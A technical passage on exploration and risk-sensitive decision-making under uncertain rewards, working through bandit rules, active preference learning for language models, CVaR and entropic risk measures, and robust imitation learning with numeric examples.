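The bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an option, not on how much its results vary, so A loses its bonus like any other reply. The bonus also grows slowly with time, so the agent never drops an option for good. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the agent tries an option whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best at most about $6\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds, unless a confidence interval fails to contain the true mean. If D is bad and its rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that allows about 260 tries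 among the first 1,000 users. An agent that knows D is one of only two kinds avoids most of these tries.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains why optimism works. An optimistic agent chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound. The best option's true mean lies below its own upper bound, so it also lies below the chosen option's upper bound. The regret is therefore at most the width of the chosen option's confidence interval. A choice with high regret must have a wide interval, and trying it narrows that interval.

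Thompson sampling, the second rule, dates from 1933 and was designed for clinical trials. The agent draws one reward function from its posterior, picks the best option under that function, and updates the posterior with the result. Here it gives D with probability $p$. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) warns against the common mistake of drawing an outcome instead of a mean reward. An agent that imagined one user's reaction to each reply would see A earn +1 half the time, and would keep choosing it over C forever. In the tutorial's example, two options have 600 and 400 successes in 1,000 tries each, and a third has 2 successes in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%, so when it explores, it tries the option that might still turn out best.

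The third rule is information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy (2014) introduced in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*. It picks the probabilities $\pi$ of choosing each option that minimise

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected regret and $g(\pi)$ is the mutual information between the next observation and the identity of the best option. In the example, C has an expected regret of $0.4p$ and teaches nothing. D has an expected regret of $0.8-0.8p$, and at even odds one user's reaction to it provides 0.28 bits. If the agent gives D with probability $q$, then $\Delta = 0.4p + (0.8-1.2p)\,q$, and $g$ is proportional to $q$. For $p$ below one half, the ratio is smallest at $q = p/(2-3p)$. From one half upwards, the agent always gives D. Without the square, the agent would give D every time even when $p$ was tiny.

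| Reactions to D so far | Probability that D is good | Optimism gives D | Thompson sampling gives D | Information-directed sampling gives D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | always | 50% | always |
| One like | 80% | always | 80% | always |
| One dislike | 20% | always | 20% | 14% |
| Two dislikes | 6% | always | 6% | 3% |
| Three dislikes | 1.5% | never | 1.5% | 0.8% |

A simpler rule might be to compute the value of information for only the next observation, as in the earlier section on when uncertainty changes nothing. This can fail when one observation wouldn't change the choice but several would. If C were worth 0.4, one like would raise D's mean to 0.36 and leave the choice unchanged, so the next observation would seem worthless. Two likes would raise the mean to 0.53, enough to change the choice to D. Russo and Van Roy give a similar example in which an agent that looks only one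 observation ahead never tries the better option.

They also show that optimism and Thompson sampling can waste effort, because both choose only options that might be the best. Suppose one of 100 replies is right for a user and a clarifying question would reveal which. The question is never the best reply, so both rules try the replies one by one. Information-directed sampling selects the question. It also gives no weight to facts that can't affect the choice, because $g$ measures information about which option is best, not about the whole reward function.

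### Noise that varies between options

When several options are informative, it matters how noisy each observation is. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, measure the information from trying option $x$ as

$$I(x)=\log\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma(x)^2}{\rho(x)^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x)^2$ is the epistemic variance of its mean reward and $\rho(x)^2$ is the variance of the noise. With Gaussian beliefs and noise, this is proportional to the mutual information.

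Suppose the agent can have a reply rated by either a careful panel, with a noise variance of 0.25, or a hasty crowd, with a noise variance of 4. If the epistemic variance is 1, the panel's rating provides $\ln 5 = 1.61$ units of information and the crowd's provides $\ln 1.25 = 0.22$. A bonus for total variance would wrongly favor the crowd, at 5 compared with 1.25 for the panel. Optimism and Thompson sampling treat the two raters the same, since the noise changes neither the upper bound nor the draw from the posterior. For reply A, $\sigma$ is 0, so a rating provides no information, whatever the noise.

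Kirschner and Krause replace an option's unknown regret with a cautious estimate, the highest upper bound of any option minus that option's lower bound. In simulations with 30 options, the best version of their rule performed as well as optimism when all options were equally noisy and better when the noise varied. Another version, which counted information about every option and not just the promising ones, explored too much when the noise was equal. They assume that the agent knows the noise levels. With human feedback, somebody has to estimate them, and comparisons alone don't determine a reward's variance.

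### Exploring by acting

An agent can explore by trying something and seeing how it turns out, or by asking someone to judge it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the two depend on each other, because a teacher compares clips of the agent's behaviour and so can judge only what the agent has done.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three reward models on a teacher's comparisons and gave a simulated robot the reward

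$$r_{\text{total}}=\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,u(s,a)$$

where $\bar r$ is the models' mean and $u$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks exponentially, so the robot explores early and later concentrates on the task. The bonus leads it to behaviour that the teacher has seldom judged, and this behaviour then appears in the clips that the teacher sees. Bonuses that reward a robot for reaching unfamiliar states ignore whether the reward there is already clear.

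On tasks such as opening drawers and unlocking doors, the method, called RUNE, did better than three such bonuses and than the same algorithm without a bonus. The gains are less certain than the averages suggest. On one task, RUNE raised the success rate from 80% to 100%, but there were only five runs, and the spread reported for the 80% is what four complete successes and one complete failure would produce. The teacher was a program that never made mistakes, so the experiments also don't show whether the bonus would still help with noisy labels.

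*UBP2* (2026) plans with ensembles that predict rewards, the environment's behaviour and long-term value. It separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in the reward model but uses total uncertainty for the other two ensembles, which leaves it open to the noisy-TV problem.

Adding a bonus to an estimate causes trouble when the estimate itself is unreliable. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, mix the two instead:

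$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}=(1-P_U)\,\bar r+P_U\,\mathcal{E},\qquad P_U=\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the reward and about what its action will lead to. Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ is $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ tries, with a maximum of 1. Two options have each been tried once and happened to earn 0.9 and 0.1. Adding $\mathcal{E}$ to each average as an ordinary bonus gives scores of 1.9 and 1.1, which favours the option that happened to earn more. EUBRL scores both at 1, whatever they earned. If the averages are still 0.9 and 0.1 after four tries each, EUBRL's scores are 0.70 and 0.30.

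Ma and Lee prove that EUBRL's regret is nearly the lowest any algorithm could guarantee over a long run. They prove the same for the number of steps on which its policy is worse than optimal by more than a small tolerance. These guarantees hold for finite sets of states and actions and a suitable class of priors. The agent also sees a reward after every action, so the guarantees don't extend directly to rewards that a network learns from comparisons.

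### Exploring by asking

When an agent tries an untested reply on a user, the user bears the consequences of a mistake. Having an annotator judge the reply first mainly takes up the annotator's time. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) study a setting between the two, in which the agent acts and earns its reward as usual but incurs a penalty if it chooses to see what the reward was.

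The right decision about B is easy to compute. Suppose the agent gives B to the first of $n$ users, pays $c$ to see the reward, and then gives the remaining users the better of B and C. This is worth $0.6(n-1)-c$ on average, compared with $0.2n$ for always giving C. With $c=1$, trying B is better if there are more than four users. The decision about D is harder to compute, because the value of one observation depends on how many more the agent will buy after each possible result, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, say that computing the long-term value of reward information exactly is intractable even in bandit problems, so they compare approximate rules.

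For language models, the usual question is which two responses to show an annotator. Cercola and colleagues draw rewards from the posterior of the Bayesian linear head described earlier and take the response with the highest draw, as in Thompson sampling. They choose the second response using a weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ it is likely to be another strong response, while at $\alpha=0$ it is the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome under the model.

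They tested this on a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of the annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 56.1% with randomly selected pairs and between 57.7% and 59.7% with the new method, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, it was 54.9% with random selection and between 58.7% and 63.5% with the new method, from a single run. Random selection did worse with more data, which suggests a lot of noise. The best $\alpha$ also changed from 0.5 to 1. The experiment measured only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with it would improve.

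Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues had earlier run a larger test at Google DeepMind, described in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). They used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input called the epistemic index. For a fixed index, the network is an ordinary reward model. The more its rewards change with the index, the more uncertain it is. Their network had ten small heads on a frozen language model, and the index selected a head.

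A good epistemic network should represent how two unknown outcomes are linked. For reply B, the chance that any one user is pleased is 50%, and so is the chance that two users are both pleased. A model that treats the uncertainty as independent noise puts the chance that both are pleased at 25%. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore scored their models on pairs of labels. The epistemic network predicted pairs much better than a single reward model did, though the two were about equally good at predicting one label at a time.

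For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 responses and an algorithm picked two for a simulated judge. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of picking them:

- Passive exploration takes two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most between heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a head and takes its favourite response, then draws further heads until one has a different favourite.

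Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax was very good early on but later fell well behind, perhaps because it also used comparisons on responses that were clearly not the best. The judge was noisy and would have given the same label twice only about 62% of the time. The language model never changed, and in the final test it wrote 100 responses and the reward model picked one.

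### Efficient Exploration at Scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), from the same group, extended this work to a language model that learns as the labels arrive. The experiments started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as coding, mathematics and summarisation. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human judge. It scored both responses and sampled its choice from the Bradley-Terry model.

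The epistemic network has one main head, which gives the ordinary reward estimate, and 100 pairs of extra networks. Each pair has a prior network, whose random weights never change, and a trainable network. The reward for index $z$ is the sum of the two outputs in pair $z$. Suppose the right reward for a familiar response is 1, and two prior networks give it 0.7 and −0.4. The trainable networks paired with them learn to output 0.3 and 1.4, so both sums are 1. On an unfamiliar response, the trainable networks haven't learned to offset the prior networks' outputs, so the sums can differ widely. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

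After every batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. For every pair of responses, each of the 100 sums predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first.
3. The judge sees the pair whose predicted probability has the greatest variance.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model with the judge's choices, and then the language model with the reward model's scores.

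The variance in the third step is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the label. If all 100 sums give a probability of 50%, the label has a variance of 0.25, all of it aleatoric, and the pair scores 0. If half give 90% and half give 10%, the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. For a prompt to identify the sentiment of a sentence, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

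Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration, but it doesn't weigh information against regret. It is the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It probably works better here partly because the 16 responses come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer of them are obviously bad.

Each model's win rate was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated judge would prefer its response to one from the starting model. The baseline was offline training, which collects all its labels on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm matched offline training with 200,000, a measured gain of more than ten times in label efficiency. According to the paper, earlier work on active exploration had reported gains of two to five times.

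The thousandfold gain in the abstract is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels,

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac na\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves until a million labels with the new algorithm matched a billion with offline training. The billion is 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, whereas in the 2024 study every method's performance appeared to level off.

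Even the tenfold gain isn't due to uncertainty alone, because the new algorithm also trains online. Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods. One restarts training every 400 batches with labels on the latest model's responses. The other updates both models after every batch but shows the judge a random pair from the 16 responses. Both did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance did better still. The paper shows these differences only as curves and doesn't quantify how much each part contributes to the gain. Online training also needed a small positive constant added to every training signal, without which performance collapsed after a while. The 2024 study is cleaner evidence for the value of uncertainty, because all its methods left the language model unchanged.

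These results seem to conflict with Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving used ensembles without prior networks and didn't generate new responses as they went. Either difference might explain the better results.

Prior networks may also measure ignorance poorly. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found that with standard random prior networks, uncertainty nearly vanished in the gaps between clusters of training data. Uncertainty stayed high there with prior functions that control how fast predictions can vary with the distance between inputs. The test used small regression problems, and the remedy needs a meaningful measure of that distance.

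The algorithm also doesn't choose its prompts, only the responses. In Young's example of two reward functions that disagree only about medical advice, it could learn which was right only if some prompts were medical. Asghari and colleagues list choosing prompts as future work. The same simulated judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the win rates show how fast the model learned to produce responses that judge prefers. Learning might be slower from people whose opinions change or who can't judge a difficult answer.

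### When exploration is unsafe

Exploration is worthwhile when mistakes do little harm and the agent has many chances to use what it learns. Russo and colleagues contrast advertisements on a website, where each visitor can see a different one, with a billboard that every driver sees for months. A poor choice of billboard costs far more, and the advertiser learns much less from it.

Exploration can cause serious harm. Suppose reply B is still equally likely to be good or bad for everyone, but the bad version has a reward of −100, perhaps because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Optimism gives B to the first user, because a reward of 1 is still plausible, and Thompson sampling does so half the time. Neither rule considers how bad the bad version is. Information-directed sampling does, and gives B to each user with a probability of only 0.8%. But the agent learns nothing from giving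 C, so that probability doesn't fall while it keeps giving C, and on average it tries B after about 124 users. Even an agent that maximises total expected reward would give B to the first user if it expected at least 126 users, because the combined expected gain for later users would outweigh the first user's expected loss.

EUBRL would be more reckless at first. When its uncertainty is at its maximum, it gives the estimated reward no weight, so a prior belief that an option is harmful has no effect. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' agent learns a separate policy for doing the task well, but uses its exploring policy for every interaction during training. That is reasonable in a simulator, where its actions can't cause harm.

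Asking is usually safer. If a pharmacist reads reply B before any user does, the chatbot learns the same thing and nobody takes the drug. Annotators can also compare experimental responses that no user will see. This protects users only if the reviewer can recognise the harm, which is harder with a long computer program than with a wrong dose. Asking also reveals only the hazards that the questions cover. For example, active inverse reward design can't learn about lava if its training environment has none.

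## Risk-sensitive choice under an uncertain reward

An exploring agent adds a bonus to options it is uncertain about. If a mistake would be serious, or if the agent couldn't learn from it, a penalty may be more suitable. A risk measure turns a distribution of rewards into one number, which for a cautious agent is usually below the mean when the reward is uncertain. If an agent maximises this number instead of expected return, its uncertainty can change what it does even if it will never learn more about the reward.

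### Four risk measures

The worst case is the lowest reward that the agent considers possible, however unlikely. Mean minus variance subtracts some multiple of the variance from the mean. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The entropic risk measure is

$$-\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

which gives low rewards exponentially more weight than high ones. A smaller $\beta$ means more caution.

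For a single user, replies A and B each have even odds of +1 and −1, and C earns 0.2 for certain.

| Risk measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 75% | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.2 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.2 |

C scores best on every measure and also has the highest expected reward. If C earned −0.2 instead, an agent that maximises expected reward would switch to A or B, which are worth 0 on average, while a cautious agent using any row of the table would stay with C and accept a small certain loss.

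A variance penalty counts rewards above the mean as heavily as rewards below it. Suppose a reply earns either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so its mean minus half its variance is −7.5. An agent using this rule would prefer a reply that always earns 0, even though the uncertain reply never earns less. The other three measures never rank the uncertain reply below the certain one.

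Value at risk, a measure from finance closely related to CVaR, is the reward that an option reaches or exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose a reply earns 1 with probability 96% and −100 with probability 4%. Its value at risk at 95% is 1, which ignores the possible loss of 100, but its CVaR over the worst 5% is about −80. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR because value at risk ignores such losses and because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems.

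When the distribution consists of a few separate values, the boundary of "the worst 10%" can fall in the middle of one of them. A general formula handles this:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the confidence level, so $\alpha=0.9$ refers to the worst 10%. For continuous distributions, the best $\sigma$ is the value at risk.

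### Pessimism as a contest with an adversary

The entropic measure is the pessimistic formula mentioned earlier, which Hahami and colleagues derive from a contest with an imaginary adversary. The agent believes that the reward follows a distribution $p$. The adversary can replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward of a reply is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

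$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

If changing the distribution were free, the adversary would put all the probability on the lowest reward. Because it costs something, the best strategy is to tilt $p$ towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The logarithm of $Q^*/p$ is $-r/\beta-\ln Z$. Averaging this under $Q^*$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the adversary's penalty, $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]-\beta\ln Z$. Adding the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ cancels the first term and leaves $\tilde r=-\beta\ln Z$, the entropic measure.

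For reply B with $\beta=1$, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 50% to 88%, which lowers the expected reward to −0.76. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.33 for this change gives the −0.43 in the table.

The derivation also connects three rules for combining the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues had proposed taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. As $\beta$ grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive and the entropic formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. For values in between, the formula expands into a series,

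$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots$$

where $\kappa_3=\mathbb{E}[(r-\mu)^3]$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance penalty is exact. For other distributions it is only an approximation.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.56.

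| β | Exact entropic reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

With $\beta=10$, the approximation is good. With $\beta=1$, it isn't cautious enough, because it doesn't register that the disagreement is all on the low side. Including the next term of the series overshoots to −1.10. With $\beta=0.25$, the approximation gives −3.92, well below the score of every model, and no adversary who only reweights the ten scores could push the reward that low. (These figures divide by ten to get the variance. Dividing by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do, lowers the approximations further, to −0.22 and −4.49 for the last two rows.)

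Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian version as the default. Ensembles are small, so even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of 71% for five models. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small and tends to give too high a value when computed from a few samples. A developer could keep the Gaussian version and avoid its worst failure by never letting the result fall below the lowest score.

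Hahami and colleagues also propose setting the variance penalty from the KL penalty used in training, which leaves developers one fewer number to tune. A weak KL penalty lets the policy move far from the reference model, where the reward model is less reliable, so more pessimism is reasonable. But the derivation doesn't require the two coefficients to be equal, since the KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves and the variance coefficient limits the adversary. They acknowledge that they set them equal for simplicity.

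### Why a similar argument gives optimism

The same paper derives its optimistic formula from probabilistic inference. After shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, it takes $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a reply with reward $r$ is optimal, and averages this over $p$. Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, then gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times this average. This is the best policy under a KL penalty if the effective reward is

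$$\tilde r=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so a possible high reward raises the average more than an equally likely low reward lowers it. The ten-model reply now has an effective reward of 1.78, above its mean of 1.2.

The optimism comes from conditioning on success. With $\beta=1$, learning that B is optimal raises the probability that it pleases everyone from 50% to 88%. An agent that follows this formula evaluates each reply as if it had already learned that the reply was optimal. The optimism also depends on assuming that the probability of being optimal rises exponentially with reward. If it rose linearly, only the mean reward would matter, not the uncertainty around it. So Bayes' rule alone doesn't favour optimism, and the choice between the two formulas depends on whether the developer is more worried about missing a good reply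 or about giving a bad one.

### Ignorance or noise?

For a single user, all these measures treat A and B alike. Over many users, though, noise averages out and ignorance doesn't, as in the earlier case of 10,000 users. The variance of the total reward from $n$ independent users is $n$ for A and $n^2$ for B.

| Risk measure, applied to the average over 10,000 users | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.00005 | −0.5 |
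| CVaR, worst 10% | −0.02 | −1 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −0.00005 | −0.43 |

A developer who cares about the overall result should therefore be wary of B and almost indifferent to A's risk. The developer also has to choose whether to apply the entropic measure to the average reward or to the total. The measure is additive over independent rewards, so if we apply it to the total with $\beta=1$, A is still worth −0.43 per user however many users there are.

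The average doesn't show the 5,000 or so people whom A displeases. If A is a medicine that makes them ill, the other half's improvement doesn't compensate them. B harms the same number on average, since it has an even chance of harming all 10,000 or nobody. But if B is bad, the developer can learn this from the first user's reaction and withdraw it, whereas A can go on harming half its users while the average stays where the developer expected. When feedback arrives quickly, this is a reason to worry more about A than about B.

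Aversion to noise between users amounts to a view about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Ranking replies by the entropic measure for a single user is equivalent to ranking them by the average of $-e^{-r/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a fall in reward from 0 to −1 counts 2.7 times as much as a rise from 0 to 1. A developer who thinks harm deserves this extra weight could build it into the reward function. The reason for aversion to ignorance is instead that one mistaken belief can affect every user at once.

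An agent can give the two kinds separate penalties, as *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* proposes. The paper is by Depeweg and colleagues, and its agent minimises expected cost plus

$$\sum_t\sqrt{w_e^2\,\text{(epistemic variance)}_t+w_a^2\,\text{(aleatoric variance)}_t}$$

where $w_e$ and $w_a$ are weights that the user chooses. With $w_e=1$ and $w_a=0$, A would get no penalty and B would get a penalty of 1. Reply D from the previous section, which either 80% or 20% of users like, would get 0.6 for ignorance alone, 0.8 for noise alone and 1 for both.

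Depeweg and colleagues tested the idea on simulators of an industrial plant and a wind turbine. Their agent knew the cost function but was uncertain about how the machine would respond, so the results bear only indirectly on uncertain rewards. It learned from a fixed set of records from a system already running, and those records covered only a small part of the possible situations.

On the industrial simulator, a policy that ignored risk did well in the agent's own model but badly in the simulator. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between low cost and accurate predictions, and adding a penalty for noise made results worse. On the wind turbine, the best policies came from also penalising noise strongly, because turbulence has a large effect on average cost in the noisiest conditions.

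The industrial result suggests another reason to penalise epistemic uncertainty, which is that real posteriors are approximate. An agent with a correct posterior could minimise expected cost without a penalty. With an approximate posterior, an agent that searches for the policy with the lowest predicted cost tends to find one whose cost the model underestimates. Depeweg and colleagues show that the epistemic variance is the expected squared error in the model's predicted cost, so penalising it keeps the policy where the predictions are reliable.

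### Hedging between reward functions

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can carry on over an unfamiliar floor pattern because a mistake would matter little. A car that plans for the worst case may never merge onto a busy motorway, while one that plans for the average may drive into the unfamiliar object.

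Their method, BROIL, mixes the two. For a policy $\pi$ with expected return $V^\pi(R)$ under reward function $R$, it maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^\pi(R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V^\pi(R)\big]$$

With $\lambda=1$, the agent maximises expected return, and with $\lambda=0$ it considers only the worst part of the distribution. The return is already an average over chance events in the environment, so the CVaR term measures only the risk from uncertainty about the reward function.

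BROIL solves this exactly as a linear program, which requires a finite set of states and a known environment. Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous movement and unknown environments in a method called PG-BROIL (PG stands for "policy gradient", a way of improving a policy in small steps). It starts with samples from a posterior over reward functions and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment.
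2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward function.
3. Find the reward functions under which the policy does worst.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its return under all the reward functions, with extra weight on the worst ones.

With ten equally likely reward functions, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.8$, the two under which the policy does worst get a weight of 0.3 each, and the other eight get 0.05 each. As the policy improves under those two, it may come to do worst under others, which then get the extra weight. The method needs more computation than ordinary training but no additional runs in the environment, which are often the most resource-intensive part.

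In one test, a simulated robot moved towards a goal and could take a shortcut through grey areas. The extra reward there was 40 or 50 with a total probability of 70%, nothing with probability 20%, and −40 or −500 with probability 5% each. The average is +5, but the average over the worst 10% is −270. With a high $\lambda$ the robot drove straight through the grey areas, and with a low $\lambda$ it almost entirely avoided them. At $\lambda=0$, where training focuses only on safety, training became unstable, and the result was worse than at $\lambda=0.2$ in both average return and CVaR.

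The researchers then used Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, described earlier, to infer the posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In the TrashBot task, which used three comparisons, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a robot that maximised the average reward under the same posterior. Both the average reward function and the most probable one rewarded the robot just for being in the white area, so a robot could score well on either while collecting little rubbish. Many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative reward, and a robot that hedged against these had to collect rubbish.

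TrashBot doesn't show that maximising the average is the wrong goal. The average reward function also rewarded collecting rubbish, and a robot can do that without leaving the white area, so the best policy for the average would have done both. Part of PG-BROIL's advantage must come from steering training away from an easy but mediocre policy. The researchers also reported results for the best value of $\lambda$ they tried. Still, an existing method that was averse to risk from chance in the environment, but not from uncertainty about the reward, collected only 1.1 pieces.

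A simulated arm provided a test closer to the lava problem. The demonstrations never entered one region, so they gave no evidence about its value, and the posterior ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive values. The posterior average was positive, and the arm that maximised average reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps there and reached the target about as well. This comparison assumes that entering the region is a mistake, but in a companion test with the same kind of arm, entering it was worthwhile on average, because the region gave a bonus of 2 with probability 80% and a penalty of 2 with probability 10%.

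PG-BROIL's clearest gain was on the Atari game Boxing, where the true score is hits landed minus hits received. The average reward function mostly rewarded landing hits, so the agent trained on it stayed close to the opponent and was hit in return. PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. Hedging improved the true reward here, not just the worst case, though the experiment used only three training runs.

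### Caution where comparisons are scarce

BROIL needs a posterior over reward functions. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how uncertain the reward is from how many times people have judged similar behaviour. A path that won two of three comparisons has the same win rate as one that won 200 of 300, but the second path's win rate is a far more reliable estimate.

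UA-PbRL uses a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, to represent how likely a path is to beat an average one. The distribution's two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. With counts of 2 and 1, the estimated probability is 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With counts of 200 and 100, the estimate is the same, but the standard deviation is only 0.03. A neural network predicts the counts for new paths, and these influence the rewards that a second network learns. The agent then learns a distribution of returns and picks actions by CVaR.

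In the second of three simulated mazes, UA-PbRL spent about 5 time steps per episode in a risky area, compared with 98 for the next best method, and earned almost the same average reward (65.4 against 65.8). A harder task with a four-legged robot showed the usual tradeoff between caution and average reward. UA-PbRL had the best average over the worst 10% of episodes (−2,215 against −2,577 for the runner-up), but its overall average was lower than that of five of the six alternatives. Removing either the learned counts or the CVaR objective made the worst episodes worse.

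It is hard to tell which kind of uncertainty the agent avoided. The risky areas added random noise to the robot's movements, which made paths through them more varied, so people would rarely have compared any particular path. Noise and ignorance of the reward therefore occurred in the same places, and the distribution of returns combines them. The reward network's loss function also favours a smaller spread whatever the data, as Lou and colleagues' alternative loss does. Even so, the learned spread was wider in the risky part of a small test grid.

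Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and report that UA-PbRL reduced harmful answers to potentially harmful prompts. They say this happens because harmful answers are rare in the training data, so their rewards are uncertain and a cautious policy avoids them. This works only if the rare answers are the harmful ones. The same caution would penalise an unusual answer that was better than any in the data. In the jailbreak tests of distributional preference learning, by contrast, the uncertainty came from two conflicting standards, not from a shortage of data.

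### The zero-point problem

Comparisons and demonstrations reveal only differences in reward, so developers are free to choose which outcome counts as zero. This choice doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected reward, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that the choice can reverse the decision of an agent that plans for the worst case.

In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $w\cdot\phi$. If a developer adds a constant $\phi_0$ to the features of every option, each candidate reward function shifts by its own constant, $w\cdot\phi_0$. Suppose this lowers the rewards of B and C by 1 under the hypothesis that people like B, and raises both by 1 under the hypothesis that people dislike B.

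| | B, original | C, original | B, shifted | C, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If people like B | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| If people dislike B | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

The difference between B and C is the same as before under each hypothesis, so comparisons between them cannot distinguish the two versions. Worst-case choice nevertheless switches from C to B, as do mean minus half the variance, CVaR over the worst 10% and the entropic measure with $\beta=1$. Whichever option the developer treats as the zero point looks safe, because it earns 0 under every hypothesis.

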